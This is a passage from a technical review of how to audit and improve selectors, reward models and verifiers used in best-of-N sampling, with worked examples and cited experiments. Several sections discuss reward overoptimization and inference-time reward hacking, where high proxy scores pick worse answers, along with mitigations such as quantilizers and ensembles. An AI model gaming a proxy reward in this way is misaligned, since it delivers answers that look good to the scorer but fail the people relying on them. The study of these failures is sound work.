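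The gap between the two correlations is smaller when tasks differ less. On 512 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, only 30% of the variance in correctness lay between problems, and the correlations were 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. Iyengar found that a patch verifier on SWE-bench Verified scored a correct patch above a wrong one 79% of the time when the two patches could come from different issues, and 75% of the time when they came from the same issue.

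Mixing tasks even modestly can distort a forecast. Iyengar predicted how much nine judge calls per answer, instead of one, would help on the science questions of GPQA. With 64 candidates, the real gain was 4.8 percentage points. Using the judges' average error rates over all questions gave a forecast of 10.0 points, because those rates actually vary with question difficulty. Using each question's own error rates gave a forecast of 4.6 points.

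Recovery can also mislead if the pool contains candidates that are easy to reject. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each pool, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, even though GPT-5 had not become any better at distinguishing the four serious answers. In a test closer to normal use, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers from a single generator. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The test used 24 prompts, so the true recovery could be quite different.

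### Ties and direct comparison

GPT-5's recovery was low partly because it used only about 20 different scores. It gave two answers to the same prompt the same score in about 67% of comparisons. When the scores differed, the better answer had the higher score 67.6% of the time.

Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare answers directly, using 7,000 pairs for which separate scores were also available:

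| Method | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

The large gain suggests that GPT-5 could often tell which answer was better but lost this information when it scored each answer separately. In the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference scores differed, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time.

These recovery figures are for choosing between two answers, which is easier than choosing among four. The pairs also included 500 controls in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. GPT-5 got nearly all of these right, which raises the recovery figures.

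Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a stricter test that used four answers per prompt and compared all six pairs. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate scores. On 40 prompts, GPT-5's was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate scores. Comparison also used about twice as many tokens. GPT-5's 79.8% is too far from the 21.0% in the main study for these small samples to settle which method is better, but the results do show that a gain on pairs may not carry over to larger pools.

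### Four measures and their uses

| Measure | How to calculate it | Use it to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Divide the selector's average gain over a random pick by a perfect selector's | How much of the possible benefit the selector delivers |
| Top-choice accuracy | Count the share of tasks for which it picks the best candidate | How often its choice could not have been better |
| Within-task correlation | Subtract each task's average from the scores and the outcomes, then correlate what is left | Whether better candidates for the same task get higher scores |
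| Calibration error | Group candidates by stated probability of success, and average the gaps between stated and observed rates | Whether the probabilities are right as numbers |

Recovery is the best single measure for a system that must return one candidate. Top-choice accuracy counts choosing a slightly worse candidate and choosing a terrible one as the same error, and it requires a rule for ties when several candidates are equally good.

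Calibration matters when someone uses the score as a probability, but it is a poor measure of how well a selector chooses. Suppose a generator solves easy tasks 80% of the time and hard tasks 20% of the time, and a selector gives every candidate 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard ones. The selector has zero calibration error, but it can only choose at random because all candidates for a given task get the same score.

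Recalibration doesn't fix a poor selector either, because a correction that only stretches or compresses the scale leaves the order of the candidates unchanged. When Landesberg applied such corrections to the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points.

### Why the top scores need their own check

A within-task correlation gives equal weight to all candidates, but the result of a large search depends mostly on the highest scores, as the last section showed. A fault in the top 1% of scores can therefore ruin a large search while hardly changing the correlation.

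Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, propose a check called *tail calibration*:

1. Draw a large pool of candidates for each task, and record every candidate's score and true outcome.
2. Rank the candidates within each task. Let u be the share of the task's candidates that score no higher than a given one.
3. Plot the average true outcome, Q(u), against u for all the tasks together.

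Best-of-N gives a weighted average of this curve. The weight at position u is N × u^(N−1), which has the same form as the probability ratio for best-of-N in the last section, so the expected outcome is

V(N) = ∫ Q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, from u = 0 to u = 1

The curve also shows whether one more candidate would tend to help. Adding a candidate to N others moves the choice from below position u to above it if all N are below u, which has probability u^N, and the new one is above u, which has probability 1 − u. The product u^N × (1 − u) is largest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of the tenth candidate depends mostly on the curve near 0.90, and that of the hundredth on the curve near 0.99. The extra candidate tends to help if the curve rises there and to hurt if it falls.

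If the curve never falls, drawing more candidates never lowers the expected outcome. If it rises to a single peak and then falls, the expected outcome also has a single peak as the number of candidates, N, grows, and a developer can stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't improve it. The method can't establish that an N larger than the pool is safe. A fault in the top thousandth of the scores would hardly show in pools of 32 but would matter a lot for a system that draws 1,000 candidates.

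Gui and colleagues summarize the top of the curve in one number, the average outcome of the top-scoring eighth minus the average outcome of all candidates. A negative value means the top-scoring candidates are worse, on average, than a random pick. They calculated it for 13 reward models on five benchmarks, using pools of 32 answers from Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

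Six of the 65 combinations had a negative value, all on the programming benchmark MBPP+. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, success peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. Three others already did worse than a random pick with two candidates, and lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32.

Gui and colleagues tested whether the number is useful in advance by splitting the prompts for each combination into two halves. If the number was negative on one half, they limited N to the value that had worked best on that half, then measured success on the other. Across the six combinations with negative values, the limit raised success by an average of 9.2 points compared with always using 32 candidates.

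Using each half in turn gave 130 tests, and limiting N clearly helped in nine of them. The risk estimated from tail calibration was higher for a case where the limit helped than for one where it didn't 98.3% of the time. The figure for plain pairwise accuracy was 97.2%, and the difference could easily be chance. Eight of the nine cases came from MBPP+, so either measure could do well just by separating that benchmark from the rest. The reason to use tail calibration is that, unlike pairwise accuracy, it can show where N becomes too large. In one simulation, a selector that ordered 83% of pairs correctly still gave worse results when N was large.

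The same experiments show that an audit should use the same input format as deployment. Gui and colleagues had a Tulu reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. With the question and answer in the usual format, accuracy did not clearly fall as the number of candidates grew. When the input contained only the answer, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256. The missing question does not fully explain the drop, because accuracy also did not clearly fall when a placeholder replaced the question in the usual format.

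### Do reward-model benchmarks predict results in use?

Most developers start with a published benchmark because running their own test takes more work. These benchmarks usually measure how often a reward model scores a good answer above a bad one. Developers may later use the reward model to choose among candidates or to help train a generator through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which changes the generator so that its answers score higher.

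Frick and colleagues built PPE to predict the results of RLHF, since a full training run for every reward model would be too expensive. They scored reward models on 12 metrics across 12 domains. They also ran RLHF and had people vote on the resulting models to see which metrics best matched the votes.

The best evidence on best-of-N comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most with one good answer and three bad ones. About 70% of the prompts come from people's real, unreleased chats. The team also checked for overlap with 20 widely used tests, since a benchmark could seem to predict performance on those tests just because it contains the same questions.

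Malik and colleagues then had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers by a Tulu model on seven other tests. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average best-of-16 result was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from poor ones for best-of-16 selection. However, all the answers came from one generator with 8 billion parameters, and the reward models varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation more likely. The benchmark may be worse at predicting which of the top few reward models is best.

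A high rank also doesn't show how much a reward model will help a stronger generator. Skywork-Reward-V2, which led this benchmark, did little better than majority voting in the mathematics tests by Guan and Du.

For RLHF, the benchmark was much less informative. Malik and colleagues trained a generator with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores went with poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good generators. Results were much worse when the reward model and the generator came from different base models, even if the reward model had a top score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) also reports that a higher score on the original RewardBench did not always lead to a better generator. In its experiments, a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to make answers longer during training, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable.

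Benchmarks also predict best-of-N performance poorly when quality depends on the individual reader. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how reward models rank on benchmarks with how they rank in best-of-N. The rank correlation was 0.26 for its own benchmark and 0.09 for each of two alternatives. The reported correlations are all multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison included only six reward models. With so few models, even a correlation of 0.26 could easily be due to chance.

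A benchmark is therefore a reasonable way to choose a few reward models to try for best-of-N, but it doesn't replace a test on the developer's own tasks.

### Designing an audit

A sound audit copies the conditions in which the selector will work:

1. Choose a random sample of tasks like those in deployment, leaving out any that the selector saw in training.
2. Draw candidates from the deployed generator with its normal settings. Check that no candidate also appears in the selector's training data.
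3. Score every candidate in the deployed format, then run every candidate, including those the selector would reject.
4. Calculate recovery and top-choice accuracy at the N the system will use, and compare the selector with simple rules such as a majority vote.
5. If the audit is also used to choose N or a score threshold, report the final result on a separate set of tasks.

Keeping training items out can change the result a lot, as ForeCritic's lower accuracy on new programs showed.

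Testing with the right number of candidates (N) is just as important. With the patch verifier that Iyengar studied, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1% when there was only one patch per issue. The verifier rejected some correct patches, and there was no other patch to use instead. With at least four patches per issue, a strict threshold was a better choice.

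One pool gives results for every N up to its size, because the auditor can average over all smaller pools within it. Suppose four candidates, from the highest score to the lowest, are wrong, right, right and wrong. Of the six possible pairs, the top candidate wins three, the second wins two and the third wins one. The results are:

| N | Chance of a correct choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 50% |
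| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 0% |

A real audit would average such results over many tasks. Candidates for the same task share its difficulty, so the margin of error depends mainly on the number of tasks. In Landesberg's data, outcomes for about 500 randomly chosen prompts gave a recovery of 23.2%, with a 95% interval from 17.3% to 29.1%. Using all 5,000 prompts narrowed the interval to between 18.8% and 23.2%. Choosing prompts where the judge's top two scores were close made the estimate less precise than choosing at random.

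The audit has to be repeated when the generator changes. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score wrong answers by two Llama models on MATH-500. With 16 of the reward models, the larger Llama model's wrong answers passed a fixed score threshold more often than the smaller model's. This difference disappeared after Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed.

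Running every candidate can take a lot of machine time. If each program takes nine hours, an audit of 100 tasks with eight candidates each would take 7,200 machine-hours. When an action can't be undone, running every candidate may be impossible. In either case, a developer can execute the selector's choice on a random half of the tasks and a randomly chosen candidate on the other half, provided a random choice is safe. The difference in average outcome estimates how much better the selector does than a random choice. It doesn't give the recovery, because nobody learns how good the best candidate would have been.

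## What can be done when the selector is imperfect?

If an audit shows that a selector makes serious mistakes, the developer can change the selection rule, draw fewer candidates, run the doubtful ones, or retrain the selector. The best option depends on where the mistakes occur and how many true outcomes the developer can collect.

### Marking down unfamiliar candidates

Because learned selectors are less reliable on unfamiliar candidates, a cautious rule subtracts a penalty for unfamiliarity before it takes the maximum. In this invented example, scores and unfamiliarity are in standard deviations, and the penalty has a weight of 1:

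| Candidate | Proxy score | Unfamiliarity | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Best-of-N picks A, and the cautious rule picks B. Any penalty weight above 0.47 would change the choice from A to B. Switching to B helps if A's high score comes from a fault in the reward model, but if A is an unusual and excellent solution, the penalty discards the best candidate in the pool. A weight of 1 is right if the reward model overrates candidates by one more unit, on average, for each extra unit of unfamiliarity, which can be checked only against true outcomes.

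Yu and colleagues use a small network to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They train it to reproduce the internal features that the reward model computes for ordinary answers, and use its error on a new answer as the penalty. The training answers come from the generator and need no labels. They call the method *caution* because it reverses the curiosity technique, which uses the same kind of error to reward an agent for exploring unfamiliar states.

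They tested it with a small Llama generator, the OASST reward model and up to 512 candidates per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Test | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

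The network had trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two tests show how well the penalty works on problems from outside its training set. On both, the best rule at 512 candidates was to ignore the reward model and pick the most familiar answer. The combined rule at 512 candidates did worse on these tests than the reward model alone with a smaller, well-chosen number of candidates.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. In one case, the reward model ranked a wordy, wrong answer first out of 1,000, even though the answer ignored the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th, but a simple format check could also have rejected it.

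The method takes about as much extra computation as scoring each candidate a second time. Its accuracy also depends on which features the network learns to reproduce. When the features came from a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 candidates was at most 74.9%.

### Limiting the effect of a high score

Another approach limits how much selection can raise the probability of any one answer. The cautious rule that Huang and colleagues propose has a setting β and works as follows for scores between 0 and 1:

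1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold at which the candidates' average excess over it equals β, counting candidates below the threshold as zero.
3. Draw new candidates one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to its excess.
4. Return the first accepted candidate. If N draws bring no acceptance, return one more draw unchecked.

Suppose a generator writes five kinds of answer equally often, with scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and β is 0.12. The threshold is then 0.5, because the top two scores exceed it by 0.2 and 0.4, which averages 0.12 over the five kinds. The rule returns the 0.9 answer about two thirds of the time and the 0.7 answer about one third.

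Suppose the generator also produces a badly overrated answer, with a score of 1, once in 1,000 draws. Best-of-N with 1,000 candidates returns it 63% of the time. The cautious rule returns it about 0.4% of the time, however large N is, because an excess of 0.5 multiplies its probability by only 0.5/0.12, or about 4. But the cautious rule is just as unlikely to return a brilliant answer that is equally rare and has the same score.

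The best β is about ε/√C, where ε is the reward model's typical error and C measures how far the target policy is from the generator. Developers rarely know either number, so they have to tune β on labelled outcomes. On GSM8K, accuracy with a fixed β hardly fell as N grew. But Yu and colleagues point out that the rule seldom beat best-of-N with a well-chosen N. The rule also needs a second set of candidates.

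A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the highest-scoring fraction q of the candidates. This makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the generator. If one in 1,000 of the generator's answers is harmful and q is 10%, at most one in 100 selected answers is harmful, even if the selector scores harmful answers highest.

Best-of-10 has the same worst-case factor of 10, but the quantilizer's picks score higher on average. If scores are normally distributed, the top 10% of a large pool average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of 10. The quantilizer needs many more candidates to reach that average, and with a pool of 100 it returns the top-scored one only 10% of the time. The quantilizer's guarantee is useful only if the generator's ordinary answers are rarely harmful.

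### Averaging several reward models

Averaging the scores of several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. If each model's error has variance τ² and any two errors have correlation c, the average of k models has error variance

τ² × (c + (1 − c)/k)

In the earlier normal model with equal variances for quality and error, one reward model had a recovery of 71%. Five reward models raise recovery to 91% if their errors are independent, but only to 79% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of reward models can't raise recovery above 82%.

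A more cautious version uses the lowest score that any model gives a candidate, or subtracts a penalty when the models' scores differ. This works if the models give different scores to the answers they overrate. If they all learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all give a long, wrong answer a high score. In 2023, Coste and colleagues reported that such ensembles reduce overoptimization, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they do not eliminate it. The compute needed for scoring grows in proportion to the number of models.

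### Choosing how many candidates to draw

A developer using best-of-N may not need a new selection rule if they choose the right N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding that N. It needs a sample of candidates with both proxy scores and true outcomes, and searches for the setting beyond which true outcomes start to get worse. It can also tune the temperature of soft best-of-N, which lets a system keep a large pool of candidates but rely less on the proxy scores.

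The search is easy if the true outcome has a single peak as N grows. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that any bounded true outcome changes direction at most once, but a counterexample shows that this is too broad. Suppose the earlier selector, whose top 2% of scores were right only 20% of the time, is always right in its top 0.01%. Its success rate is then 61% with 10 candidates, 27% with 100 and 71% with 10,000. A single peak is guaranteed only under a further condition, such as a single peak in the tail-calibration curve of Gui and colleagues.

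Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use a method that needs no true outcomes. For each prompt, it estimates how closely the scores crowd towards the maximum. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the share of answers within u of the maximum is modelled as

share = u^(1/κ)

The share of answers scoring above 0.9 is 1% with κ = 0.5 and 32% with κ = 2. The method works much like best-of-N when κ is small and moves towards the rule of Huang and colleagues as κ grows. Hsu and colleagues report better results than with fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, across a range of generators and reward models.

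The method assumes that the shape of the score distribution shows how far to trust high scores, but an accurate reward model and a poor one could produce the same scores. The estimate also depends on the scale of the scores. If someone squares every answer's distance from the maximum score, the ranking stays the same but κ doubles, so the method becomes more cautious even though the selector is just as accurate.

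### Running only the doubtful cases

A selector that gives probabilities can decide the clear cases and leave the others to a trial. Lee and colleagues report how accurate ForeCritic is on the pairs where its confidence passes a threshold. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

| Threshold | Pairs decided without running | Accuracy on those | ForeCritic's accuracy on the rest | Overall accuracy if the rest are run |
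|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 79.4% | – | 79.4% |
| 0.7 | 72.2% | 86.8% | 60% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 38.3% | 95.2% | 70% | 81% |

The last column assumes that the agent runs both programs and keeps the one with the better validation score, which is the right choice for 72.2% of pairs in the whole corpus. Under this assumption, the stricter threshold leads to more runs and worse choices. The choices are worse because ForeCritic is more reliable than the trial on pairs with a confidence between 0.7 and 0.9, where it is right about 77% of the time. If trials revealed the true outcome, the stricter threshold would lead to better choices. Validation scores may also be less reliable on the doubtful pairs, where programs are probably closer in quality.

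This approach works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. Before it was trained on program results, the same model was 89% confident on average but right only 54.5% of the time. Even on the 22.7% of pairs where it was most confident, it was right only 63.5% of the time. Most programs in ForeCritic's test pairs also appeared in its training data, so a developer should recheck its confidence thresholds on new tasks.

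### Accepting a list with a limited share of failures

A laboratory that tests many protein designs has a different aim. It wants a list in which most designs work. *Conformal selection*, which Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès introduced, limits the expected share of failures on such a list, called the *false discovery rate*. One version works as follows:

1. Collect n earlier candidates with known outcomes.
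2. For each new candidate, count the earlier failures that scored at least as high. Add 1 and divide by n + 1 to get its p-value.
3. Order the m new candidates from the lowest p-value to the highest.
4. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most α × k/m, and accept the first k candidates.

Here α is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. Suppose a laboratory has results for 199 earlier designs and wants to choose from 100 new ones with α = 20%. Seven of the earlier failures scored at least as high as the 20th-ranked new design, so its p-value is 8/200, or 0.04. The limit for k = 20 is 0.2 × 20/100, which is also 0.04. If no list of more than 20 designs passes, the laboratory accepts these 20. About 4 of the 100 new designs should be failures with scores this high, which is 20% of the 20 accepted.

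This guarantee holds even if the selector is inaccurate, but a poor selector leads to a short or empty list. The guarantee does require *exchangeability*: shuffling the earlier and new candidates together would not change their joint probabilities. This condition fails if the earlier designs were tested only when they passed a filter, or if a new program wrote the new designs. It also fails if the new candidates are winners of best-of-N and the earlier ones are ordinary draws, because the winners' scores are inflated. To fix this, the earlier candidates would also have to be winners from the same procedure. Even when the condition holds, the limit on failures applies on average over many lists, so a particular list can exceed it.

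### Planning a budget from a small pilot

With a fixed budget, extra candidates compete with extra checks. Iyengar developed a planner called SPLIT, which makes this choice using results from a labelled pilot:

1. Draw several candidates, typically 8 to 64, for each of a set of tasks. Record which are correct and what the verifier decides.
2. Estimate how task difficulty varies, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how often repeated verifier calls make the same mistake.
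3. List the affordable plans, each with its own mix of generators, number of candidates and number of verifier calls.
4. Predict each plan's success with the formula for imperfect verifiers, and use the plan with the highest prediction.

Iyengar tested the plans on tasks outside the pilot and measured how many percentage points they lost compared with the best plan in hindsight:

| Decision | SPLIT's loss | Fixed rule | Fixed rule's loss |
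|---|---|---|---|
| Generators for MATH, simulated verifier | 0.54 | Always use the strongest model | 12.35 |
| Judge calls on MATH-500 | 0.06 | Always make nine calls | 1.69 |
| Judge calls on GPQA | 0.02 | Always make one call | 2.58 |
| Patch score threshold on SWE-bench Verified | 0.33 | Always use 0.5 | 2.62 |

The strongest model lost so much on MATH because small budgets did not cover even one answer from it. The planner instead sampled three answers from a smaller model. SPLIT's predictions can be useful even when they are inaccurate, because an error that affects every plan equally doesn't change their order. On MATH, the largest error in predicted success averaged 11 points, but the plans lost only 0.54 points.

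The planner did not always clearly beat simple rules. On programming problems with real tests, its advantage over always using the strongest model was small enough to be due to chance. The choice among the planner's several versions can also matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every task lost 2.36 points.

The main drawback is the labelling required. The pilot on MATH used 32 answers to each of 64 problems, or 2,048 labelled answers. Collecting that many labels is practical when a program can check the final answer, but not when each label takes a nine-hour run. The pilot tasks must also resemble the later ones.

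SPLIT can also show when more judge calls are a waste. As noted earlier, a majority vote lowers the precision ceiling if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Iyengar measured both factors for a change from one call to nine:

| Test | Factor for wrong answers | Factor for right answers | Tasks where the ceiling moved as the factors predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 1.05 | 1.03 | Fell on 61% |
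| GPQA | 0.75 | 1.07 | Rose on 86% |

On MATH-500, success changed by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, so the extra calls did harm mainly by using budget that could have gone to more candidates.

### Checking only some of an agent's steps

A coding agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and comparing several possible actions at every step takes a lot of computation. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter verifier that limits these comparisons to some of the steps. The verifier scores the action the agent proposes, and the agent carries it out if the score is high enough. Otherwise the agent proposes alternatives, and the verifier picks the best of them.

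To make the training data, they replayed alternative actions from 6,000 steps of successful runs and recorded what happened. GPT-5.6 then graded the actions using those results. The verifier therefore learned from trials but runs nothing itself when it chooses. The table shows results on SWE-bench Verified, with costs relative to the same agent without a verifier:

| Method | MiniMax-M2.7: issues resolved | Cost | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: issues resolved | Cost |
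|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 75.5% | 1.00 | 72.6% | 1.00 |
| Choose among three complete runs | 75.9% | 3.50 | 74.3% | 4.19 |
| Agent's own model compares actions at every step | 75.3% | 3.35 | 72.7% | 3.99 |
| Trained verifier checks selected steps | 77.2% | 1.09 | 74.3% | 1.13 |

The trained verifier asked for alternatives at fewer than 4% of steps. This approach clearly uses less computation than the other methods, though the figures leave out the computation for running the small verifier, which has to score every proposed action. The gain over using no verifier is less certain, because it is about 1.7 points for each agent and the reported margins of error are mostly around one point. For MiniMax, Zou and colleagues chose the threshold using 202 tasks from the same benchmark. The DeepSeek result is better evidence because they used a common threshold without tuning it separately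 for that agent.

More checking did not reliably help. On the 202 tasks, the agent resolved 68.5% of issues without a verifier. With a score-only version of the verifier, it resolved 72.3% when the verifier triggered alternatives at 0.5% of steps, but 67.2% when it did so at every step. Zou and colleagues suggest this is because the verifier was trained on very different actions by strong and weak models, while one agent's alternatives often differ only slightly.

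### Retraining on the candidates that ran

Each time a system executes its chosen candidate, it observes the true outcome and can use it to retrain the selector. These outcomes are especially useful because they come from the high-scoring candidates that selection favours. Lee and colleagues leave this continued learning to future work. ForeCritic learns from pairs of programs for the same task, so running only the winner would give it a new training example only if another program for that task had also run.

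Retraining a selector only on the candidates it chooses creates a bias, because overrated candidates run and get corrected, while underrated ones can stay underrated indefinitely. Suppose type A programs are worth 0.60 on average and type B programs 0.70, but the selector scores them at 0.65 and 0.50. It always picks A, and retraining lowers A's score to 0.60. A still wins, so B never runs and its score stays at 0.50. The selector's record would look excellent, since its predictions for A would be right on average. If it had scored B at 0.80, it would have picked B, and retraining would have corrected the score.

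The system can avoid this by sometimes picking at random. If it picks at random among eight candidates on 10% of tasks, the selector's top-ranked candidate has a 91.25% chance of running and each of the others has a 1.25% chance. Training then has to correct for these unequal chances by weighting each outcome by 1 divided by its candidate's chance of running, so outcomes from the top-ranked candidate get a weight of about 1.1 and outcomes from the others get a weight of 80. This removes the bias on average, but a few outcomes with a weight of 80 can dominate a small dataset and make the result unreliable.

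Random picks also lose a tenth of the selector's gain over random choice. This loss is reasonable for programs in a sandbox, but random actions may be unacceptable for a robot or an agent with access to a bank account. Such a system can limit its random picks to candidates that pass a safety check, but the rejected candidates are then never tried, so any good ones among them go undetected.
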